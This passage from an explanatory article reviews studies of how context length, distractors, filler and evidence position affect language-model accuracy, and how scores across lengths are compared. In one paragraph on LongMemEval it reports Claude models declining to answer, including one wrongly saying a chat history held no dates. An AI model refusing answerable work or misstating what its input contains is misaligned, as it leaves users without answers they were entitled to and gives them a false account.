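| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 25.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both questions perfectly in the short contexts, so it had the necessary knowledge of brandade. In the longest contexts, it still answered the direct question every time but got the indirect one right only 37.5% of the time. The filler and the evidence were the same for both questions, so the loss comes from the combination of a long context and an indirect question. Each cell covers only 16 prompts, so one answer is worth 6.25 points. Gemini 3 Flash's apparent gain with length is two answers, and GPT-5's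 loss is one answer.

The same researchers built a second test with filler made of short, unrelated facts, such as a charity distributing winter supplies. The model had to combine two hidden facts, for example that a company launched a fitness band and that the company is based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% up to 1 million characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters, while its score on the indirect *NOLIMA* questions fell from 87.5% to 50% over the same range. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the high scores to filler that looks nothing like the evidence. But the questions in the second test also share words with the evidence, and the text contains every fact the model needs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the filler.

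### Did Chroma isolate the effect of length?

In the experiment on similarity, Hong and colleagues kept each question and its evidence fixed and added irrelevant text. They conclude that they "isolate input size as the primary factor in performance decline". Their design rules out harder questions as the cause, but two of their other experiments show that the content of the filler changes the score when its length stays the same.

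One experiment shuffled the sentences of the filler, and the average score of the 18 models rose for every combination of evidence and filler. The researchers had expected the hidden sentence to be harder to spot in shuffled text, because it would no longer interrupt an argument. Both versions of the filler contained the same sentences, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference. The result may also be relevant to FLenQA, where continuous book text usually lowered accuracy more than a series of separate paragraphs did, although Levy and colleagues didn't test sentence order.

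In the other experiment, Hong and colleagues placed the sentences about writing and the sentences about search software in both collections of filler. Among the essays, models found the search-software sentences significantly more easily than the writing ones, which were more similar to the essays. Among the research papers, models found both kinds about equally easily. This is odd because the difference in similarity to the filler was larger there (0.654 against 0.394) than among the essays (0.529 against 0.368). Hong and colleagues say that two topics are too few for a general conclusion. The comparison is also flawed because the two kinds of sentence belong to different questions, and one question may be easier.

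So each of Chroma's curves shows the effect of adding more of one particular text. Scores fell with length in all the conditions, so it is unlikely that a single odd choice of filler caused the decline. But the size of the drop depends on the filler as well as the length, and a tester who used only shuffled essays would have reported a smaller drop. Hong and colleagues mention a similar result from Latent List, a benchmark in which a model carries out a fixed number of operations on a list in a computer program. Filler made of extra operations that cancel each other out lowered scores more than filler made of print commands.

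Hong and colleagues' most realistic experiment changes even more at once. It uses 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about a user's past chats with an assistant. They asked each question twice, once with the full chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version. Letting the models reason first raised both scores but didn't close the gap.

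This is a fixed-question test with two length levels, and the short one gives a baseline score. The gap between the two scores is useful to anyone deciding whether to send a model a whole chat history. It can't be attributed to length alone, because the full histories also contain distractors, and the model has to find the relevant parts before it can use them. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did.

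### At the start, in the middle or at the end

The best-known result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was high when the document was near the beginning or end and lower in between, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

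Later studies found several different patterns:

| Test | Where models did best |
|---|---|
| *Lost in the Middle* | Both ends |
| FLenQA, models from 2023 | Often the end, and for some models the middle was worst |
| FLenQA, reasoning models from 2025 | No difference |
| Chroma, finding one sentence | No notable difference across 11 positions |
| Chroma, copying a long list of repeated words with one odd word | Odd word near the beginning |

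Chroma's two results come from the same report and much the same models, so the task matters. Hong and colleagues found no position effect, but they limit that finding to searches for a single sentence. In *Lost in the Middle*, the other documents competed with the one that held the answer, so a weak spot in the middle may reduce accuracy more.

The effect of position also depends on a model's training. *LongCrafter* (2026) placed the answer document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 20. Models trained on the paper's data found it almost perfectly at every position. Models trained on other data got worse as the document moved towards the end, falling to about 71% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B and 40% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Large models usually show the opposite pattern, doing better at the end than at the beginning, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention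 Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Testers therefore have to measure the effect of position for each model rather than apply a standard correction.

*Mixing Matters* (2026) varies the position of the evidence while keeping the questions fixed. Each question has ten documents and appears in ten versions that differ only in where the answer document is placed. The researchers also measured a score with the answer document removed and a base score with that document alone. On 200 of the questions, they shuffled the other nine documents, which changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. A much larger difference between positions is therefore unlikely to come from the order of the filler.

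Position can also change the apparent effect of length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalyses data that Liu and colleagues released. When the answer document came first, accuracy barely changed from 10 documents to 20 or 30, so a test that always put the evidence first would have shown almost no effect of length. Moving that document within a set of 20 changed accuracy more. The position test used only one model and 40 questions, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for longer contexts.

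### Keeping the position comparable across lengths

Testers usually describe position as relative depth, the share of the context that comes before the evidence. In *HeadMem* (2026), for example, the evidence is at depths of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in contexts of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. With 58 combinations of question and evidence, this gives 290 prompts at each length. The mix of depths is then the same at every length, but the number of tokens between the evidence and the question is not:

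| Relative depth | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,200 | 28,800 | 115,200 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 90% | 800 | 3,200 | 12,800 |

Evidence placed in the middle of every context is 16 times as far from the question in the longest context as in the shortest. If the tester instead keeps the evidence 800 tokens from the question, its relative depth rises from 90% to more than 99%. Distance and relative depth both stay constant only when the evidence is at the very end, which may be the model's best position. A tester has to choose which one to fix, or run the test both ways.

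The usual remedy is to balance the evidence's position, either by testing the same set of depths at every length, as *HeadMem* and LV-Eval's needle tests do, or by placing the evidence at random, as LV-Eval's other datasets do. Random placement needs fewer runs per question but makes each question's result noisier.

Balancing makes the averages comparable, but they may not show where the loss occurs. Suppose a model answers 90% of the Varnby questions correctly at 8,000 tokens, whether the evidence is at the start, in the middle or at the end. At 128,000 tokens it still answers 90% correctly when the evidence is at the start or the end, but only 45% when it is in the middle. The average falls from 90% to 75%. A tester who asked the same questions at the same two lengths, but put the evidence only at the end, would have reported no loss, and one who put it only in the middle would have reported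 a loss of 45 points.

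## Does length hurt by itself?

Most of the losses described so far have a cause other than length, such as distractors, missing evidence or evidence in an awkward position. It is less clear whether a model does worse on a longer context when none of these problems is present. Some experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found that even blank or hidden filler lowered scores, while others found that irrelevant text barely lowered them. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in the filler and in whether the model had to find a fact or work something out.

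### Models that could copy out the evidence

Du and colleagues made the best-known case for a pure length effect in October 2025. They took four kinds of short problems and split each problem into evidence and a question. In GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the evidence was the description of the situation with some worked steps. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the evidence was the text of the problem and the question was the four options. The task in HumanEval is to write a short program. In VarSum, which they created, the task is to add three of 50 variables whose values are given. The evidence always came first, in one piece, followed by filler from Paul Graham's essays and then the question.

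A model that does badly in this arrangement may not have found the evidence. To check, Du and colleagues ran a separate test in which the model had to copy out the evidence and the question exactly. Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens of filler, the same share as with none. Yet its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly two-thirds of its margin over guessing. On VarSum, Mistral-7B still copied the evidence correctly 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%.

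The copying test shows that a model can retrieve the evidence when asked, but not that it used the evidence when answering, because the instructions were different. The model wrote out the problem before thinking about it in the copying test, but had to give the number of the correct option straight away in the MMLU answering test. Copying also got worse in some cases. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral's copying score had fallen by 28.9 points on MMLU and Llama's by 17 points on VarSum.

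### Blank and hidden filler

Essays contain words that might distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with filler that should distract it less. They first replaced the essays with whitespace. They then put the whitespace before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question at every length. Finally, they masked the filler, which left only the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

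| Filler | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Whitespace between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

On MMLU, the loss was about 20 points regardless of the filler, which is the study's strongest evidence that length matters by itself. On VarSum, however, replacing the essays with whitespace removed nearly half of the 85-point loss, and moving the evidence next to the question removed more than half of the rest. Most of the VarSum loss therefore came from the content of the filler and the position of the evidence.

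On GSM8K and HumanEval, masked filler hurt performance more than whitespace did. This is odd, because masking leaves the model with nothing irrelevant to process. It suggests that masking itself does some harm.

Stronger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o still got every VarSum question right and lost 1.0 point on MMLU, though it lost 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

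Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model copies the relevant evidence out of the long context, then answers from a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Not all of the gain came from shortening the context, since the same procedure raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a question-answering task that requires combining information from several documents. The remedy only works if the model copies the right text, and the small open models failed to do so too often on that task for their results to be reported.

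Mistral does better with the short prompt, which confirms that something about the long context was hurting its performance. We can't tell what, because the short prompt removes the extra tokens, the essays and the distance all at once.

### A reply using visible neutral text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, published a reply in November 2026. (This is a different Liu from the first author of *Lost in the Middle*.) The task is pure retrieval. Each context contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu gave the model the same evidence and question in four settings:

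- with nothing else in the context
- with visible neutral filler, made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
- with competing statements in the same wording as the evidence, giving codes for various nouns
- with neutral filler that is masked, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues

Within each trial, the three longer contexts had the same total length and the evidence in the same place, and differed only in the material around the evidence.

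Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered 96% to 99% of the questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler. With the filler masked, it answered 48% to 54% correctly, and masking the random numbers lowered its accuracy by 46 points. With competing statements, it answered 11% to 21% correctly at all lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct code. At 32,000 tokens, visible numbers typically lowered this probability by less than half a percent. Masking the same numbers divided it by about 3, and competing statements divided it by more than 100.

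So 32,000 tokens of neutral text did no harm in this task, but the same text did when the model couldn't see it. Three other models also did well with neutral filler, though Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy was 91% at 2,048 tokens.

The figures for competing statements need more caution. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so about one statement in 51 was also about the river and gave it another code. The average number of these conflicting statements grew with the context, from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 3.2 at 2,048 and 50.5 at about 32,000. Nothing in the wording marks 4821 as the true code, so, as with the two rival clock repairers in Varnby, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model read badly.

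Liu's own breakdown suggests the same thing. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens with no conflicting statement, accuracy was 97% to 100%, even though the context was full of similar sentences about other nouns. With at least one conflicting statement, it was 25% to 52%, about what a model would score by guessing among two to four codes. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so the experiment can't show how much similar but non-conflicting statements would hurt at those lengths.

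Other experiments suggest that distractors do harm even when they don't contradict the evidence. Near-miss sentences did harm in Chroma's tests, and in the study by Repantis and colleagues, so did highly relevant competing passages that didn't contain the answer.

### How much attention the evidence keeps

Liu explains the results by the way a language model distributes its attention. Each time the model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it seems. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the evidence has score s* and each other token j has score s(j), the share left for the evidence is:

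share = e^s* / (e^s* + sum over all other tokens j of e^s(j))

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 12, and each token of neutral filler has a score of 0. In the softmax, the evidence contributes e^12, or about 163,000, and each neutral token contributes 1. With 32,000 neutral tokens, the evidence keeps 163,000 / 195,000, or 84% of the attention. Without the filler, one competing token that also scores 12 takes half the attention, and ten of them leave the evidence with 9%. A near-copy of the evidence therefore reduces its share of attention far more than thousands of unrelated tokens do.

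Neutral text can still hurt under this formula. With a million neutral tokens in the same example, the evidence keeps only 14%. If real models behave like this, a test at 32,000 tokens can't rule out a loss at much longer lengths.

A model has many attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel. Liu measured the evidence's share of attention directly in the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short context. Competing statements lowered that share from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31, depending on the model. Across 126,473 trials with five models, the logarithm of the share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, and the logarithm of the context length for 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

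This is a correlation, since Liu didn't alter the attention to see whether the answers changed. The correlation comes mostly from trials with conflicting statements. In contexts without them, the share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found the same mechanism in more natural text. They kept the context length fixed and varied the proportion of hard distractors in the filler. These were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that didn't contain the answer. The rest of the filler was either a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. At 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentence, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance on one question set came when hard distractors went from none to 10% of the filler. The increase from 10% to 100% accounted for the other 42%.

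In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention score of a hard-distractor token was on average 5.83 higher than that of a token from the repeated sentence. Because e^5.83 is about 340, one hard-distractor token receives as much attention as 340 repeated-sentence tokens. When 10% of the filler is hard, that part receives 34 / (34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the attention that goes to filler. This explains why the first few distractors have a large effect and later ones add little.

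Gao and colleagues also shortened the contexts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the proportion of hard distractors the same. Accuracy rose steadily, which they attribute to the reduction in length. But the number of hard distractors also fell to about a fifth, and the softmax formula depends on their number rather than their proportion. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of competition.

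Another of their experiments is better evidence that length itself hurts. They started with a context of 131,000 tokens and removed only random passages, keeping about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors. As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about as much as when they removed only hard distractors. If random passages drew as little attention as the repeated sentence about grass, removing them should have made little difference. Either random Wikipedia passages compete for attention more than that sentence does, or the extra text also hurts accuracy in some other way.

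### Why hidden text is not neutral text

Masking hides the filler, so the model sees only the evidence and the question, but the position numbers still count the hidden tokens. If the evidence ends at position 200 and the filler has 30,000 tokens, the question starts at position 30,201. In training, a model sees such long distances only when text fills them, so Liu argues that masking tests how the model reacts to an unfamiliar gap, not the effect of length alone.

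The retrieval results support this. The evidence was equally far from the question in the visible and masked versions, so distance alone can't explain why only the masked version did badly. The effect also varies between models: masking hurt the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B much less.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, examines how distance affects a model internally. It focuses on rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding positions. The method rotates pairs of numbers in each token's representation by an angle that depends on the token's position, and each pair rotates at its own speed. In a typical set-up, the fastest pair makes over 5,000 full turns across 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

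The fast pairs help a model distinguish neighbouring positions, but over long distances their contribution to the attention score behaves like noise. This noise can change which token scores higher, so a head that should attend to countries may score "France" above "chair" at a short distance but below it at a longer one. If the model reduces the weight of the fast pairs to avoid such reversals, it gets worse at distinguishing adjacent positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single comparison of this kind can't avoid both problems beyond some context length.

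They then examined Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were more prone to reversals, while tasks that require retrieving several items were more prone to confusion between positions. Adjusting the fast pairs raised accuracy by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These gains are the best results from a search over many adjustments, so a user who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less. Still, the work gives a plausible reason why distance could hurt reasoning even when retrieval remains accurate. It is less informative about masking, because the theory applies to a given distance whether or not there is visible text in between.

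Liu repeated the masked MMLU test on two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and got losses of 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. The result that Du and colleagues reported is therefore reproducible. Liu also compared several kinds of filler on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler, 4,096 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
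| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Whitespace did by far the most damage, although Du and colleagues had chosen it as the least distracting filler. It did no such damage at 2,048 tokens. A run of thousands of blank tokens is probably as unfamiliar to a model as a gap in the position numbers, so neither is a good stand-in for a long but ordinary text.

The essays are neutral filler in the ordinary sense, and they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 21.4 points at only 7,500 tokens. Liu's neutral text lowered the score of a different model by 1.6 points at 4,096 tokens, the longest context in which Liu tested visible neutral filler on MMLU. So we can't tell how much of the MMLU loss at 30,000 tokens comes from length, how much from the essays and how much from the unusual layout, in which a long text separates a problem from its answer options.

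### Hard problems after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare

A cleaner way to test reasoning is to keep the problem in one piece at the end of the context, so that the model has nothing to find. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, April 2026) did this by putting 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each of 400 Olympiad-level maths problems from IMOAnswerBench. It tested five reasoning models, whose written working is measured in thinking tokens.

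| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Thinking tokens, problem alone | Thinking tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

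All five models produced less reasoning and scored lower, although Gemini's 2.5-point drop could be due to chance. On a set of hard science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell further, from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% both times. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the maths problems 50 times each on gpt-oss-120b and Gemma, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones.

Most of the missing reasoning was checking. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after about 700 tokens with the filler and 800 without it. The reasoning after that answer, where a model normally checks its work, was 36% shorter with the filler.

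In another experiment, they took solutions that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of filler in front. It stopped thinking within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The working up to that point was identical, so the filler must have caused the difference. The model also gave the same unfinished solutions its highest confidence rating more often, 41% of the time with no filler and 85% with 16,000 tokens.

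Shorter thinking doesn't account for the whole loss. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end of Gemma's finished reasoning and had it continue. This check helped more in a short context, raising accuracy from 67.0% to 71.8% with the Shakespeare text removed, but only to 68.3% with it still there. They also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text in front. It then thought for about as long with filler as without it, but filler still lowered its accuracy on the easier problems from 96.1% to 93.8%.

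The content of the filler hardly mattered here. gpt-oss-120b scored 64.0% with Shakespeare as filler and 63.5% with mathematical lemmas and proofs. In retrieval, by contrast, it matters a great deal whether the filler resembles the evidence. In this test the model already had the whole problem in front of it, so it didn't have to pick out evidence from among the lemmas.

Longer filler had a larger effect, but not in proportion to its length. A few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 18%, and much longer filler shortened it by about half. Part of the effect therefore comes from having any unrelated text at all. All the experiments use artificial contexts, and Rodionov and colleagues don't know what inside the models causes the change.

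Long contexts seem to lower accuracy much less on easier problems. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang from the one behind *The Illusion of Robustness*) placed GSM8K problems in contexts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. With the problem at the end, all nine models answered at least 86% correctly at every length, even when the filler was other solved maths problems. Moving the problem to the middle lowered MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy by 88 points at 64,000 tokens.

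Many of those mistakes were answers to the wrong problem. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the real problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. With ordinary Wikipedia and news text as filler, moving the problem to the middle lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, although Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each condition had only 50 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by two points. But the ordinary text provides the visible neutral control that Liu's study lacks for reasoning at these lengths, and the results suggest that the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the model.

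### More items or longer items

Rodionov and colleagues also gave the models two unrelated maths problems in one message. Adding the second problem lowered every model's score at least as much as adding the plays did, although the context was far shorter. gpt-oss-120b scored 64.0%, the same as after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, and the other four models did worse with two problems than with the plays. Gemini 3 Flash, whose score had barely changed with Shakespeare, fell to 67.0%.

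*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (March 2026) tests this with up to 2,000 items in a single request. The eight tasks are simple, such as counting positive film reviews. The researchers kept only items that all the models could handle one at a time, so a failure on the whole set can't come from a hard item. The 16 models did slightly worse with 20 to 100 items, and their performance collapsed beyond that. With 2,000 items, every model succeeded less than 20% of the time.

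More items also mean more tokens, but padding each item with irrelevant sentences made little difference. With 200 items, the padding would lengthen the average context from about 27,000 to 65,000 tokens. The tests also included sets of unusually long and unusually short items. Across all the tests, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the number of tokens. Among contexts with the same number of items, the correlation with tokens was close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.12.

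The padding was labeled as irrelevant, which may have made it easy to skip. The researchers left the most expensive models out of the padding test and didn't try extremely long inputs. The results also concern exact counts and sums, where a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Even so, they suggest that scores on a benchmark like Oolong fall more because of the extra work than because of the extra length.

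### Which control each claim needs

The evidence is fairly consistent that a model loses little or no accuracy up to tens of thousands of tokens when it has to find one clearly worded statement in unrelated text. Banerjee and colleagues' results with direct questions suggest that some larger models can go much further. Liu's result is narrower than the paper's title implies, because it comes from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most people use.

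On reasoning tasks, unrelated text can lower scores even when the prompt contains the whole problem. The experiments don't show whether the number of tokens is the cause, because a little filler already has some of the effect and most of the tests use only one or two kinds of text. The loss also varies by model, from nothing to 20 points on the same problems with the same filler.

Much of the dispute comes from citing a comparison that tests one claim as evidence for another. The table lists what a tester would have to compare to support each claim.

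| Claim | Comparison it needs | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Length hurts retrieval | Visible neutral text at several lengths, with the evidence at the same depths | Liu, up to 32,000 tokens |
| Competing passages hurt, whatever the length | Strong and weak distractors in contexts of equal length, none of them contradicting the evidence | Repantis and colleagues; Gao and colleagues |
| Distance from the evidence hurts | The same visible text placed before the evidence or after it | Du and colleagues, with whitespace only |
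| Length hurts reasoning | The whole problem at the end, after several kinds of visible text at several lengths | Rodionov and colleagues, mostly at one length |
| More items hurt more than more tokens | The same items with and without padding | *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* |

Masked filler and whitespace don't appear as controls because each adds its own oddity, though they are still useful for studying how a model handles positions. The most useful missing experiment is to rerun the MMLU test on Llama-3.1-8B with the problem and its options kept together at the end, after 30,000 tokens of essays, news or fiction. If the 24-point loss remained, it would be much harder to attribute to the layout or to one choice of filler.

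## How should scores at different lengths be compared?

People who rank models usually want one number, but averaging scores over all length levels can hide the difference in long-context ability that a tester is looking for. Yang and colleagues show this with Counting Stars, a task in 100-LongBench. Four passages in the context each contain a sentence giving the number of stars a little penguin counted, and the model has to pick the option that lists the four numbers in order. Qwen2.5-7B beats Llama-3.1-8B on short contexts but loses to it at 128,000 tokens and above. Qwen has the higher average, so a reader who saw only the averages would choose the weaker model for very long texts.

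Suppose two models answer the Varnby questions at five length levels, from the evidence alone up to 128,000 tokens. Model A scores 90%, 85%, 80%, 50% and 30%, and model B scores 70%, 70%, 70%, 65% and 60%. Both average 67%, but model A is 10 points better at 8,000 tokens (the third level) and model B is 30 points better at 128,000.

An average also depends on how much weight each length gets. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 artificial tasks at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and ranked them with two sets of weights. Qwen2-72B came fourth when short contexts counted more and ninth when long ones did. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the curve of score against length, from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Because each step doubles the length, the last step, from about 500,000 to 1 million, carries half the weight, which suits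 few users except those with enormous documents. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the weights should ideally follow the lengths people use.

### Loss relative to the base score

Yang and colleagues propose LongScore, which compares a model with itself:

LongScore at length L = (score at L − base score) / base score

100-LongBench's base score is the mean of the scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. It uses these lengths because most of the models it tests were first trained with windows of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table gives results over all eight of its tasks. The long-context score is the average from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and LongScore is in percent.

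| Model | Base score | Long-context score | Drop in points | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | 18.4 | −31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | 17.6 | −30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | 7.7 | −17.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | 8.3 | −28.8 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, LongScore is (40.7 − 59.1) / 59.1 = −31.1%. Llama-3.2-1B scores half as high as Qwen2.5-14B on both short and long contexts, but it ranks higher on LongScore because it keeps a slightly larger share of its short-context score. Its higher rank is not a reason to prefer it for long documents.

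Dividing by the base score can be reasonable. If a long context makes any model miss the evidence in 30% of questions, a model with a base score of 90 drops to 63 and one with a base score of 50 drops to 35. These are drops of 27 and 15 points, but LongScore is −30% for both.

The division also makes the measure unstable when the base score is low, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If Llama-3.2-1B's base score had been one point higher, at 29.7, its LongScore would be −31.3%, just below that of Qwen2.5-14B. With 100 samples for each task and length, an error of that size is quite possible. The base contexts already contain filler, and models lost accuracy on FLenQA within 3,000 tokens, so LongScore may leave out an early part of the loss. The two Qwen models have windows of 32,000 tokens, which Yang and colleagues extended to 128,000 with a method called YaRN, so the models' LongScores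 partly measure the effect of YaRN.

### Floors and ceilings

Guessing inflates scores, especially those of weak models. Suppose two models answer four-option questions. As the context grows, model C falls from 90% to 60% and model D from 40% to 30%. Model D has the smaller drop in both absolute terms (10 points against 30) and relative terms (25% against 33%). After correcting for the 25% chance of guessing right, C falls from 87% to 47% and D from 20% to 7%. So C lost 46% of the answers it got from the context, and D lost 67%.

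Each measure answers a different question:

| Measure | Question it answers | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | How many more errors per 100 questions will a user see? | A low base score leaves little to lose |
| LongScore | What share of its short-context score does the model lose? | Lucky guesses hide part of the loss, and a low base score makes it unstable |
| Relative drop after correcting for guesses | What share of the answers it got from the context does the model lose? | A wrong estimate of the guessing rate, especially near the floor |
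| Effective length | Up to what length does the model meet a set standard? | Tiny differences near the threshold |

Questions that are too easy hide losses from all four measures. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on two kinds of task at the same lengths. The model found four planted strings in 30 of 30 trials at every length up to 28,000 tokens, so that task alone would have shown no effect of length. But when it had to follow a variable through six steps, it fell from 30 of 30 correct at 2,000 tokens to 9 of 30 at 16,000.

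### Effective length

Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest tested context at which it scores above a fixed threshold of 85.6%, which is Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens. This measure is easy to understand, and it is often shorter than the model's claimed window. All the models they tested had claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed the threshold at 32,000.

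A threshold can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in effective length. A version of Llama-3-70B with an extended window scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens, 0.2 points below the threshold, so its effective length is 16,000. With 500 examples for each of 13 tasks, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the model could easily have passed with a different sample of examples. Effective length also doesn't show how far a model's scores are above or below the threshold. Qwen2-72B and Yi-34B both have an effective length of 32,000, but at 128,000 tokens Qwen2 scored 53.7% and Yi scored 77.3%.

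Effective length and LongScore can rank the same two models in opposite orders. LWM-7B scored 82.3% at 4,000 tokens and 65.0% at 128,000. It never passed the threshold, so its effective length is below 4,000, while Phi3-medium's is 32,000. But when Yang and colleagues applied LongScore to the same results, LWM-7B ranked higher, at −13.9% against −15.1%. Phi3-medium had the higher score at every length up to 64,000 tokens, then fell to 46.1% at 128,000. For someone whose documents stay under 64,000 tokens, Phi3-medium is the better choice despite its lower LongScore.

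Verma argues that an effective length means nothing without its task, metric and threshold, and that testers should report the length where the score crosses the threshold as a range. With a threshold of 85%, Qwen3-8B's effective length for variable tracking can only be placed between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, because Verma has no usable result between those lengths. For Qwen3-14B, which got every trial right, it is "at least 28,000" tokens. Even that result needs some care with only 30 trials, because a model with a true accuracy of 88% would get all 30 right about one time in 46.

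### Testing a drop on the same questions

Once a tester has chosen a measure, chance remains a possible explanation for any drop. Suppose a model answers 100 Varnby questions at two lengths. As the context grows, 12 answers go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%:

| | Right in the long context | Wrong in the long context |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the short context | 68 | 12 |
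| Wrong in the short context | 2 | 18 |

McNemar's test uses only the 14 answers that changed. If length made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 16,384 possible outcomes of 14 tosses, 212 are at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance alone, is therefore 212 / 16,384, or 0.013.

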